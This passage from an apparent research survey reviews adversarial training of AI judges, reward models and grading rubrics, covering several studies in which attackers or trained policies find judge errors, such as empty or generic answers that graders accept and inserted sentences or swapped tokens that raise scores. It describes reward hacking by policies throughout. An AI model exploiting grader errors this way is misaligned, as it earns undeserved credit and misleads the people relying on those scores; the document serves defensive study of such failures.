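If the argument from labels is right, repeatedly finding a judge's errors and training on them should eliminate them in a practical number of rounds. Otherwise, each repair will leave other errors that the policy can exploit. Lyu and colleagues saw the second outcome on a small scale when blocking one type of exploit delayed exploitation by at most 20 steps.

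A judge can still have errors after a search stops finding them. Suppose a judge has 100 kinds of error and an attacker can find 10 of them. Once developers have trained the judge on those 10, the attacker's success rate may fall to zero even though 90 kinds remain. That is enough if a policy trained against the judge can find only the same 10, but it helps little if the policy can find 20 others. A convincing test therefore needs a different search from the one that supplied the training examples.

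### People attacking a text classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran the loop on text, with no limit on how the text could be changed. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output. It had to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt, so the errors that mattered were the injuries it let through.

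The researchers ran three rounds of attacks and trained a new classifier after each. In the first, contractors wrote stories by hand to fool the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those stories, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. People labeled the results of every round, which produced about 19,000 training examples in all.

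The repaired classifier took about twice as long to fool. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Training on the first two rounds already slowed the tool-assisted attack, so the repair carried over somewhat between attacks.

But the contractors kept finding failures, though the remaining ones were less blatant and more of them involved injuries that the text only implied. Doubling the time needed to find a failure is also a modest gain, since a computer can easily search for twice as long. Some of the gain may come from the classifier learning to recognize the style of these attacks, which would not help against attacks in a different style.

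### Retraining a reward model on an attacker's answers

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues automated both the search for errors and the labeling. The attacker was the policy described earlier, which earns a reward when one reward model gives its answer a high score and a second gives it a very low one. They turned each successful attack into a training pair, with the attacker's answer labeled as worse than an ordinary answer that the reward model had scored above average.

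The researchers based these labels on disagreement between the two reward models, with no human checks, and kept only attacks on which disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, so strong disagreement was a fairly good sign that an attacker's answer was bad.

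In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They also tested the repaired reward models with ordinary reinforcement learning rather than the search that had produced the training pairs. Policies trained with the repaired models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional reward model. Two language models and a separate reward model served as reference standards. In the experiments with a simulated reference standard, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later.

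The repair also gave more stable training than three alternatives. One averaged the scores of several reward models, and another also subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them. The third and strongest, RRM, added training pairs that contain answers to unrelated requests. RRM performed well without a search for errors, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on a wider range of bad answers.

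This is the experiment's best evidence for the argument from labels. About 2,000 automatically labeled pairs removed enough errors to delay reward hacking under a search the reward model had not been trained to resist. The attacker eventually stopped succeeding, but that is weaker evidence that no errors were left. The attacker gets little reward for an error that both reward models make, so it will tend to miss those errors. The search used by Zhang and colleagues can find them because it needs only the scores of the reward model under attack. The attacker is also unlikely to find the kind of gibberish that their search found, because it starts from a normal language model and mostly writes readable text.

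Adding more of the attacker's answers made the trained policies worse once there were many more than 1,000 pairs, and there was hardly any further gain after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers are too alike and that the reward model overfits to them. The two rounds tripled the compute used for training, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### Answers with nothing in them

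Some errors are so simple that developers can label examples of them without a second judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one found when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a generic opening phrase. The judge accepted them even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, on five sets of questions. GPT-4o accepted blank or punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time, and its highest acceptance rate for any of the ten was 53.6%.

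To repair this, they had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it as a wrong answer. An opening sentence hardly ever contains the answer, so the label is nearly always right. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and trained two judges on the combined set. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added examples. The table shows false-positive rates over all ten answers and five sets of questions.

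| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The same, trained on the ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, trained on ordinary and added examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, trained on both | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The repaired judges accept almost none of the empty answers, but the added examples account for only a small part of the improvement. Training on ordinary examples had already reduced the smaller judge's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples lowered it to 0.1%, almost entirely by reducing the rate on one set of open-ended questions from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, the rate was already 0.1% or less.

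The ordinary examples worked surprisingly well, given that they were labeled by Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty answers. Probably few of the examples contained empty answers, so the smaller judge had little chance to learn this weakness from them.

The test shows some transfer, since the training examples were full sentences and several test answers were only punctuation. But the researchers drew up a fixed list of ten answers because such answers fool other judges. Searching for answers that fool the repaired judge itself would be a harder test. This matters because a policy found the weakness in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier only after about 450 steps of training against it.

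Zhao and colleagues also found a repair that needs no training, which is to hide the question from the judge. A judge can often compare a mathematics answer with a known one without seeing the question. Hiding it cut the largest Qwen2.5 judge's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On one set of open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to grade the answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable. It lowered the largest judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

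### Training on one attack and testing with another

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether repairing one kind of error also repairs others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model that score how relevant a passage is to a query. They point out that Bukharin and colleagues had not tested their repaired reward models against standard attacks.

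Three of the attacks edit the worse of two answers until it outscores the better one. One makes random changes to characters and words, one uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, and one uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the better answer and succeeds if the score goes up at all.

Their training method requires no labels, only the assumption that an altered answer is no better than the original. If y′ is an altered version of answer y, training adds the penalty

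w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²,

where w sets how much the penalty counts. There is no penalty if the alteration lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. An alteration that raises the score by 2 points costs four times as much as one that raises it by 1. The assumption is safe for random typing errors and irrelevant sentences. It would be less safe for a thorough rewrite, which could improve the answer.

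Training on one kind of attack often gave little protection against the others. In particular, training on replaced tokens did not protect well against inserted sentences. The FAR.AI researchers would expect this. But training on several kinds of attack together worked better than training on any one kind, even against that kind. Reward models trained on several kinds also led to less reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

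The combined method applied one randomly chosen alteration to each answer, so it trained the judge on fewer examples of each kind than a method devoted to that kind. If each repair fixed only its own kind of error, the combined method should have done worse. Its success suggests that variety helps a judge learn something more general. But the combined method also shifted the numbers that represent each token inside the model, using the same sort of gradient step as an image attack, and part of the gain may have come from that.

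How thoroughly the test searches for errors also matters. Tamber and colleagues tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, a maximum of 131,072 versions of one answer. They found that smaller budgets can make a model look much more robust than it is. A repair that passes a test with a few dozen attempts per answer may therefore fail a longer search, and reinforcement learning runs can easily include tens of thousands of outputs.

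*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to find its own errors. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the reward model's score for the text so far determines which of the most likely tokens to use next. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, the method uses a language model trained to write good answers and picks tokens that lower the score. To find bad answers that it overrates, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. Each answer is labeled good or bad according to which language model wrote it.

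The researchers applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model was most confident about, since earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training most. They added a new version of each answer in these pairs, which increased the training data by 10%. RRM enlarged the same data eightfold.

They then tested the retrained models on four kinds of change that the search had not used: padding the answer with extra words, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than conventional reward models or those trained with RRM, although they did slightly worse on capitals. The repair therefore carried over to new kinds of error, but the test was mild because nobody searched for the most damaging version of each change. The researchers don't claim to have made the reward model robust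 in general, and they doubt that any method of this kind could generate every possible failure.

### Repairing the grading instructions

A judge that applies its rubric correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Suppose a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia would get full marks. Retraining the judge wouldn't help, because it applied the rubric correctly.

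*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop on the rubric before reinforcement learning starts. A language model first writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault. The attack counts only if the grading model gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no revision.

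The researchers measured the rubrics' quality by how often grading with them favoured the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the request | 70.11% |
| Revised after a model describes possible faults | 71.69% |
| Revised after a model writes answers that meet the rubric, without deliberate faults | 72.80% |
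| Best other method of generating rubrics | 73.97% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.09% |

Most of the improvement depends on producing a bad answer that gets full marks. Just asking a model to think of possible weaknesses added less than 2 points. On one group of test sets, repair raised the average number of criteria in a rubric only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the loop mostly sharpened criteria instead of adding new ones.

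Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop converges, but the attacker was the same throughout, so the plateau could also mark the limit of what that attacker can find.

Yang and colleagues also tested the repaired rubrics in reinforcement learning, which searches for a judge's errors in a different way. They trained three small policies with the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For one policy, a rival method had a slightly higher raw win rate (39.99% against 39.64%) but a lower one after correction for answer length (31.89% against 33.64%). Longer answers are a common result of reward hacking, so this suggests the repaired rubrics reduced it. Yang and colleagues call the evidence indirect. They compared the quality of the finished policies, using GPT-4.1 as the reference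 standard, and did not track how much undeserved credit the policies earned during training.

This repair has to be redone for every request, because a criterion that catches a wrong continent doesn't help grade an answer about medicine. It also leaves the grading model unchanged, although better criteria can make grading easier. Each revised criterion has to check a single requirement, whereas over a third of the wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments involved criteria with several parts. Language models confirm the faults, so an error they all share would stay in the rubric.

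### The cost in clean accuracy

The repairs that retrain a judge or text classifier have reduced clean accuracy by much less than the several points typical for images, as the table shows. For Zhao and colleagues, "before" means the judge trained only on ordinary examples.

| Repair | Ordinary test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
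| Bukharin and colleagues | RewardBench | 83.29% | 83.99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | VerifyBench | 95.00% | 94.45% |
| Zhao and colleagues | VerifyBench, hard version | 82.50% | 84.40% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Pairs from Anthropic's preference data | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Pairs from the BeaverTails safety data | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Pathmanathan and Huang used 512 test pairs for each dataset, so their larger drop in accuracy is only about nine pairs. Ziegler and colleagues found so few missed injuries that their test couldn't have detected an improvement on ordinary stories either. Tamber and colleagues report that adversarial training can improve performance on ordinary tasks, but they aimed for training strengths that reduced the loss on held-out ordinary examples. Stronger training might have hurt performance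 on those tasks.

These methods probably do little harm to a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs because of the kinds of error they repair. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, a defended classifier loses accuracy because an attacked input from one class looks just like an ordinary input from the other. An empty answer looks nothing like a good one, so a judge can learn to reject it without losing useful cues. But a judge that learns to ignore length or a confident tone does lose useful cues, and may do worse on ordinary outputs.

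The same errors are also the easiest to label. Developers already know that an opening sentence alone is not a solution and that an irrelevant sentence doesn't improve an answer. To label a fluent argument with a false premise, they have to check the argument itself, and a second judge may overrate it too.
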